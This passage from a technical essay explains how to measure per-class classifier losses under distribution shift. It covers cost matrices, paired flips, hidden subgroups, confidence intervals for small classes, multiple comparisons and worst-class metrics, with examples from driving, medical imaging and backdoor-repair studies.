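| System A | −30 | +35 | −5 |
| System B | −30 | −5 | +35 |

The diagonal cell is the per-class recall delta. Each row of changes sums to zero, so a drop on the diagonal means equal total gains elsewhere in the row, and the cells that grew show which classes the items moved to.

Dividing by row totals keeps the comparison fair when the new test has a different mix of classes, but it hides how many cases each percentage represents. A one-point rise in the share of background regions labelled "pedestrian" adds ten false alarms, as many as a ten-point rise in the cyclist row. The raw counts should therefore stay next to the percentages.

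*A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* prints both in each cell of its confusion matrix and draws red boxes around the confusions between mild and severe disease. Its macro-F1 is 0.953. Recall is 0.911 for severe infection and 0.897 for severe ischaemia (poor blood supply), so the system missed about 71 of 750 severe cases. Most errors in the matrix are between neighbouring grades rather than between healthy skin and severe disease. This difference matters because a patient whose severe infection is graded as healthy may get no treatment, while grading it as mild may mean that treatment comes too late.

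### From cells to expected harm

A cost matrix assigns a cost to every possible confusion. Multiplying the number of items in each cell by its cost and averaging gives the expected harm per item:

expected cost = sum over all cells of (items in the cell × cost of that confusion) / all items

*Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) uses this average as its main metric and accuracy as a supplementary one. For data with ordered grades, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide by more than 70 experts on biomedical image analysis, also recommends the average over an older cost-weighted score.

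In the fog example, suppose mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist does 1 unit of harm and mistaking one for background does r units. The errors on pedestrians then add up to 40 units for System A in fog, 40r for System B in fog, and 5 + 5r for either system in clear weather. If r is 100, these totals are 40, 4,000 and 505. System A would then do less harm in fog than in clear weather, even though it recognises a third fewer pedestrians, because it no longer mistakes any of them for background. This holds whenever r is greater than 7, so people who disagree about whether r should be 20 or 1,000 can still agree that System A does less harm in fog.

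*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applied such costs to German traffic signs. It assigned a cost of 10 to confusions that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80, 1 to those with a minor effect, and 0 to harmless ones. The study combined three networks in several ways and tested each combination on 6,315 images. The most accurate combination made about 95 errors, 13 of them severe and 42 minor, for a total cost of 172. Another made about 101 errors, but only 11 were severe and 24 minor, for a total cost of 134. The difference of two severe errors could easily be chance, but the ranking doesn't depend on the ten-to-one ratio, because the second combination made fewer severe errors and fewer minor ones.

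### Who sets the costs?

The usual objection to cost matrices is that no one can agree on the numbers. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Should AI See?* with an online survey, in which 520 participants answered 5,045 questions about street scenes. Each question asked how serious it would be to mistake a highlighted object for something else, with seven levels to choose from between 1 and 1,000,000, where 1 was as serious as mistaking a car for a bus. The survey randomly assigned each participant the perspective of a passenger in the self-driving car or of someone outside it.

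The average cost of mistaking a person for road was about 10^4.74 among "passengers" and 10^5.51 among those outside, nearly six times as high. Women's average was about 11 times as high as men's. In both comparisons, the two groups differed significantly across the whole cost matrix.

Chan and colleagues then used the costs in a network that labels every pixel of a scene. Such a network normally picks the most probable class, which amounts to giving every confusion the same cost and is clearly at odds with the survey responses. With equal costs, recall for people was 91.8% and precision 88.2%. With any group's costs, recall was between 93.7% and 94.6%, and precision between 85.0% and 86.2%. Using unequal costs therefore affected recall more than the groups' disagreement about the size of those costs. People outside the car rated missed pedestrians as more serious than passengers did, yet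 their costs led to slightly lower recall, probably because they also gave higher costs to mistaking other things for people.

Disagreement about the costs matters more when they are used as a score. If one cell accounts for most of the harm, a sixfold difference in its cost changes the total almost sixfold. A tester should at least use the same costs before and after the shift, and check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible values.

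Medicine sometimes has a firmer basis for scoring mistakes. A scoring rule from the PhysioNet heart-recording competitions gives partial credit for a wrong diagnosis if the diagnosed condition and the actual one have similar treatments and outcomes. As *Automatic Multi-Label ECG Classification with Category Imbalance and Cost-Sensitive Thresholding* explains, a system that always answers "normal" scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

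Shortcuts for weighting errors by severity are less reliable. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) weights each error by how strongly human annotators agree on the item's label, so that errors on clear cases count more, but it warns that unanimous agreement can reflect a shared bias. Another shortcut arranges the classes in a tree and treats confusions between distant classes as worse. For driving, *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) finds that distance in the tree captures severity only to a limited degree.

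Even when people agree on how much weight to give each type of error, that weight is an average over situations. *The missing link* (2021) points out that a missed vehicle may be hazardous close to the car and harmless far away. If people can't agree on the weights, the tester can still publish the confusion-matrix cells that grew, so that readers can apply their own.

### Flips that cancel

Comparing confusion matrices has a blind spot, because it works with totals. Suppose a system recognises 80 of 100 pedestrians on clean images and 80 on blurred ones:

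| Pedestrians | Right on blurred image | Wrong on blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean image | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong on clean image | 15 | 5 |

Recall is 0.80 both times, and if the misses receive the same labels, the two matrices are identical. Yet the system has stopped recognising 15 people. A tester can count such changes, called paired flips, only by running the system on the same items twice. The change in recall depends only on the difference between the number of items gained and the number lost, so gains and losses can cancel within a class as they do between classes.

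*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as a change from a right answer to a wrong one after a model update. *HiFA4* (2026) studies models compressed to 4-bit numbers. It reports such losses separately from gains because losses show where a model no longer has an ability it reliably had, while gains often come from noise that happens to correct a borderline answer.

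In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how much such changes cancel in language models. They took up to 500 questions from each of four question sets and placed about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question. Eight models answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. The researchers calculated how much the share of correct answers changed for each question, and defined instability as the average size of this change, ignoring its sign. They also report the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Random variation between answers would produce some change even without added text, so they estimated this amount and subtracted it.

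| Model and question set | Accuracy without added text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Drop in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced that drop to 6.4 points. On the same question set, the changes in different models were uncorrelated on average, so a list of one model's fragile questions is of little use for another. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its answers would change, but not in which direction.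 Zhang and colleagues compare questions rather than classes, so their results show gains and losses cancelling out across a whole test, not within one class.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* shows how much of a loss can be hidden by gains when images are corrupted. The study tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions about images, using 19 types of corruption at five severities. Across all comparisons between a clean and a corrupted image, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% went from wrong to right. The gains offset 40% of the losses, so accuracy fell by only 7.2 points. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary questions, because the study selected questions whose answers change under corruption.

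Some flips come from ordinary instability rather than from the shift. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examined image classifiers converted to 8-bit numbers for use on devices. Conversions that preserved accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions, but two conversions that differed only in the 256 images used to set them up disagreed with each other about as often. In a test with random noise, a tester can get a similar baseline by applying two random draws of equally strong noise and counting the flips between them. A significance test can then check whether losses exceed gains by more than chance would explain.

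Most flips occur where the model was already unsure. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), questions on which one model's confidence was below 70% made up 16% of the test but 86% to 100% of the flips in its four compressed versions. Flips on confident decisions deserve a closer look because they are harder to dismiss as borderline cases.

### Failures hidden inside a class

Newly missed items may have something in common that the class label doesn't record. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test use wheelchairs, and recall for them falls from 0.90 to 0.10 while recall for everyone else stays at 0.90. Recall for the whole class falls only to 0.86. The other pedestrians dilute the loss within the class, so a table with one row per class can't show that it is confined to wheelchair users.

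*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named the problem hidden stratification and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. In its most worrying example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. It had apparently learned to detect the drain, which was visible in 80% of the positive test images.

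The same study examined a hip-fracture model with a recall of 0.981 on 643 fractures, but only 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones. The subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the roughly 12 that the model missed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three ways to find such subsets. Experts can list and label the subtypes before the test, which takes a lot of work and misses any that they don't think of. They can also review the errors afterwards and look for patterns, which is how they noticed the drains. The third way is to let an algorithm group similar images and compare error rates between the groups. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the collapsed-lung images in the group with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method found no useful separation.

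The characteristic that defines a subgroup may not explain the errors within it. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, found that the model missed more abnormalities that appeared as distorted tissue, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. In the same analysis, density and race had no significant association with misses.

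### Finding subgroups without labels

Hospitals often lack the records needed to define subgroups. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPRA, a system that estimates missing attributes, such as age group or image quality, from the image itself and corrects the estimates using a small set of images with known attributes. When five training methods used the estimated groups on three kinds of medical image, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, which suggests that the groups capture real differences. Average performance fell in some cases.

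*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays without such attributes, using how much fine and coarse detail each image contains, which reflects sharpness and noise. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and class mix, sometimes almost twice as much. However, a doctor can't easily tell what the images in a weak group have in common.

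For text, *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) groups items by both their content and the model's predictions, because grouping by content alone leaves out how the model behaves and grouping by predictions alone puts unrelated items together. Most methods for images analyze whole pictures, but a driving test needs groups of individual objects, such as half-hidden pedestrians. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) extends the search for groups to objects within a scene.

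### Where splitting should stop

Every split leaves fewer examples in each group. Suppose a test has 400 pedestrians and records five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it was night and whether the person was a child. The attributes combine in 32 ways, leaving 12 or 13 people per group on average and perhaps none in the rarest. One additional miss in a group of average size lowers its recall by about eight points. Splitting by one attribute at a time gives ten overlapping groups with an average of 200 people each. CAPRA handles attributes separately for this reason, and it leaves out very small groups. But a failure limited to children at night would again be diluted among all children and all night scenes.

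There is no agreed minimum group size. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues let an algorithm form the groups, they compared only those with more than 100 images, but they also reported recall for the 38 subtle fractures that a radiologist had labelled. Halimi and colleagues merged all groups with fewer than ten images into one. Performance on this mixed group was often much worse than on the others but sometimes better. This is hard to interpret because the images share little except being unusual. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for small, uniform groups, since a broad one can contain several distinct failures. Small groups make sense for an engineer looking for a cause, but a published recall should be based on more examples.

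Potential harm is a better guide than the size of the performance gap when choosing which groups to report separately. Untreated collapsed lungs deserve their own row even if they are few, because missing them can be fatal. The model for bones and joints also did much worse on joint wear than overall (ROC-AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91), but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter clinically because joint wear is rarely urgent. If an algorithm found the weak group, the tester should confirm the result on new items, since such a search will also pick out some groups that did badly by chance.

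## How many examples does a class need before its loss can be believed?

When a class has only three test items, a change in one prediction can move its recall by 33 percentage points. Safety-critical classes are often rare, so critics can fairly object that many per-class figures are mostly noise.

### Rankings decided by a few recordings

*Position: Evaluation of ECG Representations Must Be Fixed* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026) shows how much noise a few cases can add to an average. It compares five methods that turn heart recordings (ECGs) into features for diagnosis. In one part of PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, the task is to detect 19 findings. One finding occurs in a single test recording, and two others occur in three each. The main score is the unweighted mean of the 19 ROC-AUCs, so every finding counts equally, as every class does in macro-F1.

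MERL ranked first with 0.853, just ahead of KED with 0.851. When Berger and colleagues removed the four findings with fewer than ten positive recordings, KED led with 0.862 to MERL's 0.847. On the two findings with three recordings each, MERL had scored 0.92 and 0.87, and KED 0.59 and 0.74. These two findings alone had raised MERL's average by 0.024 relative to KED's, about twelve times its lead. Neither ranking is firm, because the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped both times. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

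Berger and colleagues recommend reporting each finding separately, with an interval, and excluding findings with too few examples from the comparison. Exclusion makes sense when the goal is to rank methods, but in a safety test it could remove the classes that matter most. The tester should therefore keep classes with too few examples in the table and mark them as untested.

*Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (Gan, Barlow and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sort letters from epilepsy clinics into ten classes, mostly by how often the patient has seizures. Only two of the 300 test letters report one seizure every six months. Gan and colleagues report macro-F1 but use micro-F1 as the main score, because macro-averages "can be unstable and overly influenced by rare classes".

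They are right that macro-F1 is unstable. If a model finds one of those two letters instead of both, macro-F1 drops by 3.3 points. But 163 of the 300 letters belong to the class "unknown", so that class dominates micro-F1. A model that missed all 23 letters reporting daily seizures would lose at most 7.7 points of micro-F1. Micro-F1 is steadier only because it gives rare classes so little weight. Reporting a rare class's own score with an interval keeps the class visible and shows how uncertain that score is.

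### An interval for recall

In the weather study by Mahin and colleagues, the detector YOLOv8n found 50% of the trucks in clear scenes but only 5 of 22 at night. The Wilson interval shows how far chance could explain this. For an observed recall p among n items, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 5/22 and n = 22, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.43. It excludes the clear-weather recall of 0.50, which is itself precise because that test contained 2,205 trucks. Even 22 trucks are therefore enough to show a loss, but not to show how large it is. A collapse would mean a recall below 0.25, and the true value could lie on either side of that.

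Faster R-CNN found 9 of the same 22 trucks, which gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.61 for its recall. That range includes the model's clear-weather recall of 0.56, so its apparent loss could be due to chance. Neither interval accounts for the other uncertainties in this comparison, such as the change of country.

Many papers use a simpler interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval on simulated data and found that, with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The interval also shrinks to a single point if a system finds every item, as if there were no uncertainty. Wilson intervals were reliable at small sample sizes, as were Bayesian intervals that start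 by treating every recall as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues also warn against relying on the total size of a test that consists of smaller parts. A class with 50 items has a small sample even if the whole test has 9,050.

The next table gives Wilson intervals for a system that finds 90% of a class's items.

| Items in the class | Items found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
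| 30 | 27 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 300 | 270 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

It takes far fewer items to show a collapse than to show that a system is safe. If clean recall is known to be 0.90 and the system finds only 1 of 10 items under shift, the interval is 0.02 to 0.40. The whole interval is below 0.45, half of the clean value, so ten items are enough to establish a collapse. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no miss among n items is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so after n items without a miss, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. Finding all ten items would therefore only show that the miss rate is below about 30%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs 300 items without a miss, or about 475 if the system misses one.

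The number of items needed also depends on the size of the loss the test should detect. With the following numbers of items, a test with a 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting the loss when the clean and shifted sets contain different items.

| Recall falls from 0.90 to | Approximate number of items needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 690 |
| 0.80 | 200 |
| 0.70 | 62 |
| 0.45 | 16 |

Calculating these numbers before a test is called power analysis. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* provides similar methods for F1.

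### The same items, clean and corrupted

A corruption test can often use fewer items because it tests each one twice, clean and corrupted. McNemar's test counts only the items whose result changed. If corruption has no net effect, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

Suppose a system finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clean images and 83 of the same 100 in blurred ones. With blur, it misses eight people it had found and finds one it had missed. Nine coin tosses would split at least this unevenly only 3.9% of the time, so the loss is significant at the usual 5% threshold. If the clean and blurred images had shown different people, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and the same two recalls would differ significantly only with about 185 people in each set. Pairing compares each person with themselves, so the gap can't come from one set containing people who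 are harder to detect.

The advantage of pairing depends on how many results change. If the system had lost 15 pedestrians and gained 8, recall would also have fallen from 0.90 to 0.83, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 21% of the time. We would expect about this many losses and gains if the clean and blurred results were unrelated, and pairing doesn't help when they are.

A class with only five items cannot reach significance at the 5% level in this test, even if the system loses all of them, because five losses and no gains give a p-value of 6.3%. Six losses and no gains give 3.1%. For intervals around a paired difference, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account, because the usual intervals were too narrow for small samples.

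The night trucks don't allow a paired test, since the clear and night images show different vehicles.

### Items that belong together

All of these calculations assume that the items are independent, but video frames of the same pedestrian are not, and neither are heartbeats from the same patient. Seo, Park and Kim (2026), in *A Deep Learning Framework Based on Denoising and 2D Image Encoding*, tested heartbeat classifiers on 16,719 beats, but the beats came from only eight recordings and included just 16 fusion beats. For each class, they report the average recall over four random seeds and its variation. These figures help in judging the training, but they can't show how recall would change with other patients.

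A common approximation for the effective number of independent items is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is now the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose a test has 400 images of 20 pedestrians, 20 of each. If the correlation is 0.5, the images carry about as much information as 38 independent ones.

Bootstrapping can take such groups into account. In the ordinary version, the tester draws items at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. The tester calculates the score on this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. When items are related, the tester draws whole scenes or patients instead of single items.

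*AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark in which models select sentences from court opinions, computes intervals for macro-F1 over five categories by resampling whole opinions 10,000 times. It uses the same resamples for every model, so comparisons between models are paired. The intervals reflect variation between opinions but not between repeated runs of a model.

Resampling whole groups doesn't help much when there are few groups. With eight patients, every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same eight people. In simulations with small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for related items still gave unreliable intervals, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every size they tested.

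Bootstrapping can make an estimate from very scarce data look precise. For the heart finding that occurs in only one test recording, Berger and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.97 for KED, with a bootstrap interval of 0.96 to 0.98. Every usable bootstrap sample contains that same positive recording, so the interval reflects only variation among the negative ones. It provides almost no information about how well KED would detect the finding in another patient.

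### Uncertainty in macro-F1

Macro-F1 also needs a confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) reports that most studies don't give one even for a single F1. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues derived a formula for this interval in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (2021). They used the delta method, which estimates how small random changes in the counts affect the score. Bootstrapping is a more flexible alternative.

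*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) examined intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task, score and method, and macro-averages needed more cases than micro-averages. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) examined the F1 of a class that made up 10% of the items. With 30 to 100 items in total, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals rarely contained the true F1 even 90% of the time. Adding small artificial counts, which keep the score away from extreme values, made the intervals more reliable. Bowyer and colleagues again recommend Bayesian intervals for F1.

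Macro-F1 can have a narrow interval even when the score of an individual class is very uncertain. In the earlier ten-class example, the clean macro-F1 of 0.90 has an interval of less than one point on either side, while the F1 of the critical class, which has 50 items, is uncertain by about six points on either side. Averaging reduces the effect of one class's uncertainty on macro-F1, just as it reduces the effect of that class's loss. Those 50 items are only 0.6% of the test, but they cause roughly half of the uncertainty in macro-F1. The critics are right that rare classes make macro-F1 noisy, but this noise is no reason to leave those classes out of the report.

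### Hundreds of comparisons

A test of 43 classes under 15 corruptions involves 645 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, about 32 will look significant even if nothing has changed. Even with a single corruption, the chance of at least one false alarm in 43 independent tests is 89%. Hooker and colleagues found that one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was significantly affected when they pruned 30% or 50% of a network's weights. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 40% even if pruning affects every class equally.

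Picking the worst class after the test is especially misleading. If all 43 classes have a true recall of 0.90 and 50 items each, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 0.80. On new data, the same class would probably have a recall of about 0.90.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, allowed for this by simulating what chance alone would produce. They examined image classifiers that return a set of possible labels, which should contain the true one 90% of the time. If that rate held for every class, almost none would fall below 70% with 50 images each. In a test on sketches, 10% to 12% of about 1,000 classes did, which is too many for chance to explain. The worst reached 0%, although the overall rate was still about 86%.

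The best protection is to name the critical classes before the test. With two critical classes and 15 corruptions, there are 30 comparisons instead of 645. The choice should depend on how much harm an error can do, because clean results may not show which classes are at risk. For one model, CLIP, Sharma and Dutta found almost no relationship between a class's accuracy on photographs and how often its label sets contained the true label on sketches.

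A tester can also correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by that number, and Berger and colleagues used it to compare their methods. If there are no gains, the number of losses needed for significance in McNemar's test rises from 6 for a single comparison to 11 for 30 comparisons and 15 for 645. Holm's version starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each significant result, so it detects at least as many real losses as the Bonferroni correction.

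Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes a real loss easier to miss, especially in a class with few items. In a safety test, it is therefore better to treat every uncorrected warning in a critical class as a reason to collect more data. The tester can then check the suspected loss on fresh items, where there is only one comparison and the bias from picking the worst class no longer matters.

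### When there are too few cases

Collecting more cases of the class is the best solution, but random sampling is often too slow. If a class makes up one in 1,000 items, a tester would need about 300,000 random items to get 300 cases. Searching archives or staging scenes is faster, but the search must not rely on the system under test, because a search that did would mostly return cases the system already recognises.

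Pooling results across severities takes less effort but adds less information than it seems to. Thirty pedestrians tested at five severities give 150 results, but these come from only 30 people, so the tester has to bootstrap by person. Pooled recall can also hide a collapse at the highest severity.

Pooling classes creates a similar problem. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, predicted injury severity in 1,477 crashes involving automated vehicles. Only 32 crashes caused moderate or worse injuries, so they merged moderate, serious and fatal cases into one class. Each test set contained about ten of these crashes. Even perfect recall on the merged class would not show whether the model can distinguish fatal crashes from the others in the class.

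Li and colleagues added artificial crash records to the training data and kept only those that looked credible. Screening the records this way raised macro-F1 from 0.358 to 0.378 and recall for minor injuries from 0.12 to 0.18. But the published averages imply that the best version recognised almost none of the moderate or worse cases. This failure is detectable only because the test sets contained no artificial records.

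Synthetic cases can also be used for testing, but they raise similar doubts about credibility. Li and colleagues warn that an artificial record labelled as a rare class may resemble another class or be very different from any real case. Testing on 10,000 synthetic cases would make the interval very narrow, but only for recall on synthetic cases. If a system fails on realistic synthetic cases, that is a good reason to investigate, but success is weak evidence that it would recognise real ones.

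If none of these options is possible, the tester should state that the class is untested and give the number of items. A system that finds all three items in a class has a recall of 1, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.44 to 1, so the system could miss half of the cases.

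## Would a different summary number do better?

Some summary numbers change much more than macro-F1 when performance on one class collapses, while others change about as much. The table compares macro-F1 with five alternatives in the ten-class example, where recall starts at 0.90 in every class and falls to 0.10 in one. It also shows the same comparison for 43 and 100 classes.

| | Before | After, 10 classes | After, 43 classes | After, 100 classes |
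|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mean recall (balanced accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Geometric mean of recall | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Harmonic mean of recall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Worst-class recall | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean loss in the worst fifth of classes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

### Averages that penalise a low score

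Balanced accuracy is the plain mean of the classes' recalls. Because it leaves out precision, it doesn't depend on how common each class is, and fewer false alarms can't make up for more misses within a class. But averaging dilutes a loss in one class as much as it does in macro-F1, and gains in other classes can still cancel it. The two scores are the same to two decimals in every column of the table.

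The geometric and harmonic means give more influence to low values. For K classes with recalls R₁ to R_K,

geometric mean = (R₁ × R₂ × … × R_K)^(1/K)

harmonic mean = K / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + … + 1/R_K)

In the harmonic mean, a class with a recall of 0.90 adds 1.11 to the sum in the denominator. The collapsed class, with a recall of 0.10, adds 10, as much as the other nine together. Gains in the other classes do little to offset its effect. If those nine classes improved to 0.989, balanced accuracy would return to 0.90, but the geometric mean would be only 0.79 and the harmonic mean 0.52.

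Neither mean shows which class collapsed, or whether one class collapsed or all of them declined. Ten classes with a recall of 0.50 each also have a harmonic mean of 0.50. With 100 classes, the collapse lowers the harmonic mean by only seven points, which a reader could mistake for a small loss in every class.

Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, recommended the harmonic mean for image classifiers with very uneven training data. They compared five published methods on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Mean accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 51.2%, but every method had at least one class with recall of 5% or less. Du and Wu then retrained the last layer of the most accurate model to raise the geometric mean, which is easier to optimise than the harmonic mean, and averaged the new predictions with the original ones.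 The lowest class recall rose from 5% to 15%, but mean accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.8%, so a developer choosing models by mean accuracy would have rejected the new version.

### The worst class and the largest loss

Worst-class recall is the only number in the table that doesn't depend on the number of classes. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for reporting such figures alongside accuracy. It proposed several worst-case measures that testers can calculate from an existing test set. Some of these show whether a model does unusually badly on a whole group of related classes.

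The minimum doesn't show whether one class or fifty have collapsed. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) therefore averages the k lowest class accuracies. In the ten-class example, the two lowest have a mean of 0.50.

Worst-class recall can also miss a loss in one class when another class scores lower. Suppose a skin-image classifier has a recall of 0.50 for dermatofibroma, a benign growth, and its recall for melanoma falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Worst-class recall stays at 0.50. To detect the drop, a tester has to compare each class with its own earlier score.

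Song and colleagues did this in their September 2026 study of backdoor repair, which alters a model to remove behaviour that an attacker has planted in it. For each class, they calculated

class-wise loss = max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair)

Accuracy within a class is its recall. The worst-class loss is the largest loss in recall for any class, and the tail loss is the mean loss over the worst-affected fifth of classes. With 43 classes, a fifth is 8.6, so the ninth worst-affected class has a weight of 0.6. The tail loss helps distinguish cases with the same worst-class loss. For example, losses of 30, 0 and 0 points have the same maximum as losses of 30, 28 and 26 points, but in the second case all three classes have large losses.

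Song and colleagues used three kinds of attack and six repair methods, and ran each repair three times. From the versions that a repair produced, they kept those in which the planted behaviour succeeded at most 10% of the time, and then chose the one with the highest accuracy on ordinary images. They looked at class-wise losses only afterwards, so the results show what a developer would get by following the usual criteria. These are four of the 16 combinations on German traffic signs, in percentage points:

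| Repair method (attack) | Change in accuracy | Change with equal class weights | Worst-class loss | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU (Input-Aware) | +0.69 | +0.14 | 25.19 | 6.60 |
| I-BAU (WaNet) | +0.74 | +1.31 | 16.39 | 4.25 |
| D3 (BadNet) | +0.44 | +0.86 | 17.22 | 4.54 |
| Fine-Pruning (WaNet) | +1.34 | +1.87 | 5.33 | 0.94 |

After I-BAU removed the Input-Aware attack, accuracy was 0.69 points higher, but one class had lost 25 points. The traffic-sign test has classes of different sizes, so Song and colleagues checked whether accuracy had hidden the loss because the class was small. Balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, still rose by 0.14 points. A 25-point loss in one of 43 classes lowers this average by only 0.59 points, and gains in other classes outweighed it. Balanced accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 combinations, although the worst-class loss was at least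 five points in all of them.

The worst-class loss and the tail loss can rank repairs differently. On CIFAR-100 after the BadNet attack, a repair method called ANP lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, with a worst-class loss of 52 points and a tail loss of 12. Another method, NAD, had a worst-class loss of 30 points but a tail loss of 22, because it damaged many classes. A developer who needs one particular class to work would want to know which class lost 52 points, and neither number shows this.

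The damaged classes also differed from one method to another. For each pair of methods, Song and colleagues listed the worst-affected fifth of classes under each method, then divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, with a range of 0.04 to 0.75. For two lists of 20 classes, 0.22 means that they share about seven. Two random lists of 20 out of 100 classes would share four on average, so the overlap is greater than chance but too small for one method's list to be much use for another. The attacker's target class did not reliably predict the worst damage either, since in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, it was not the worst-affected class in any run.

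### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some robustness scores come with a mathematical guarantee, but averaging guarantees over classes can hide a weak class in the same way. GREAT Score estimates how much an attacker would have to change an image before a model misclassifies it. For each image, the model's lead in confidence for the correct class sets a lower limit on that change, and the score is the average of these limits over all images. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculates the average separately for each class and derives four measures from the results. The last column shows these measures calculated from recall in the ten-class example after the collapse.

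| Measure | Calculation | Ten-class example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness Disparity Index | highest class score − lowest class score | 0.80 |
| Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient | mean difference over all pairs of classes / (2 × mean score) | 0.09 |
| Worst-Case Class Robustness | lowest class score | 0.10 |
| Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score | mean score − 0.5 × disparity index | 0.42 |

Shah and colleagues applied the measures to 22 models trained to resist attacks, 17 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the weakest class was "cat" in 13 models and "dog" in the other four. Two of the ImageNet models had average scores of 0.28 and 0.36, but each had at least one class with a score of zero, which means the guarantee gave that class no protection.

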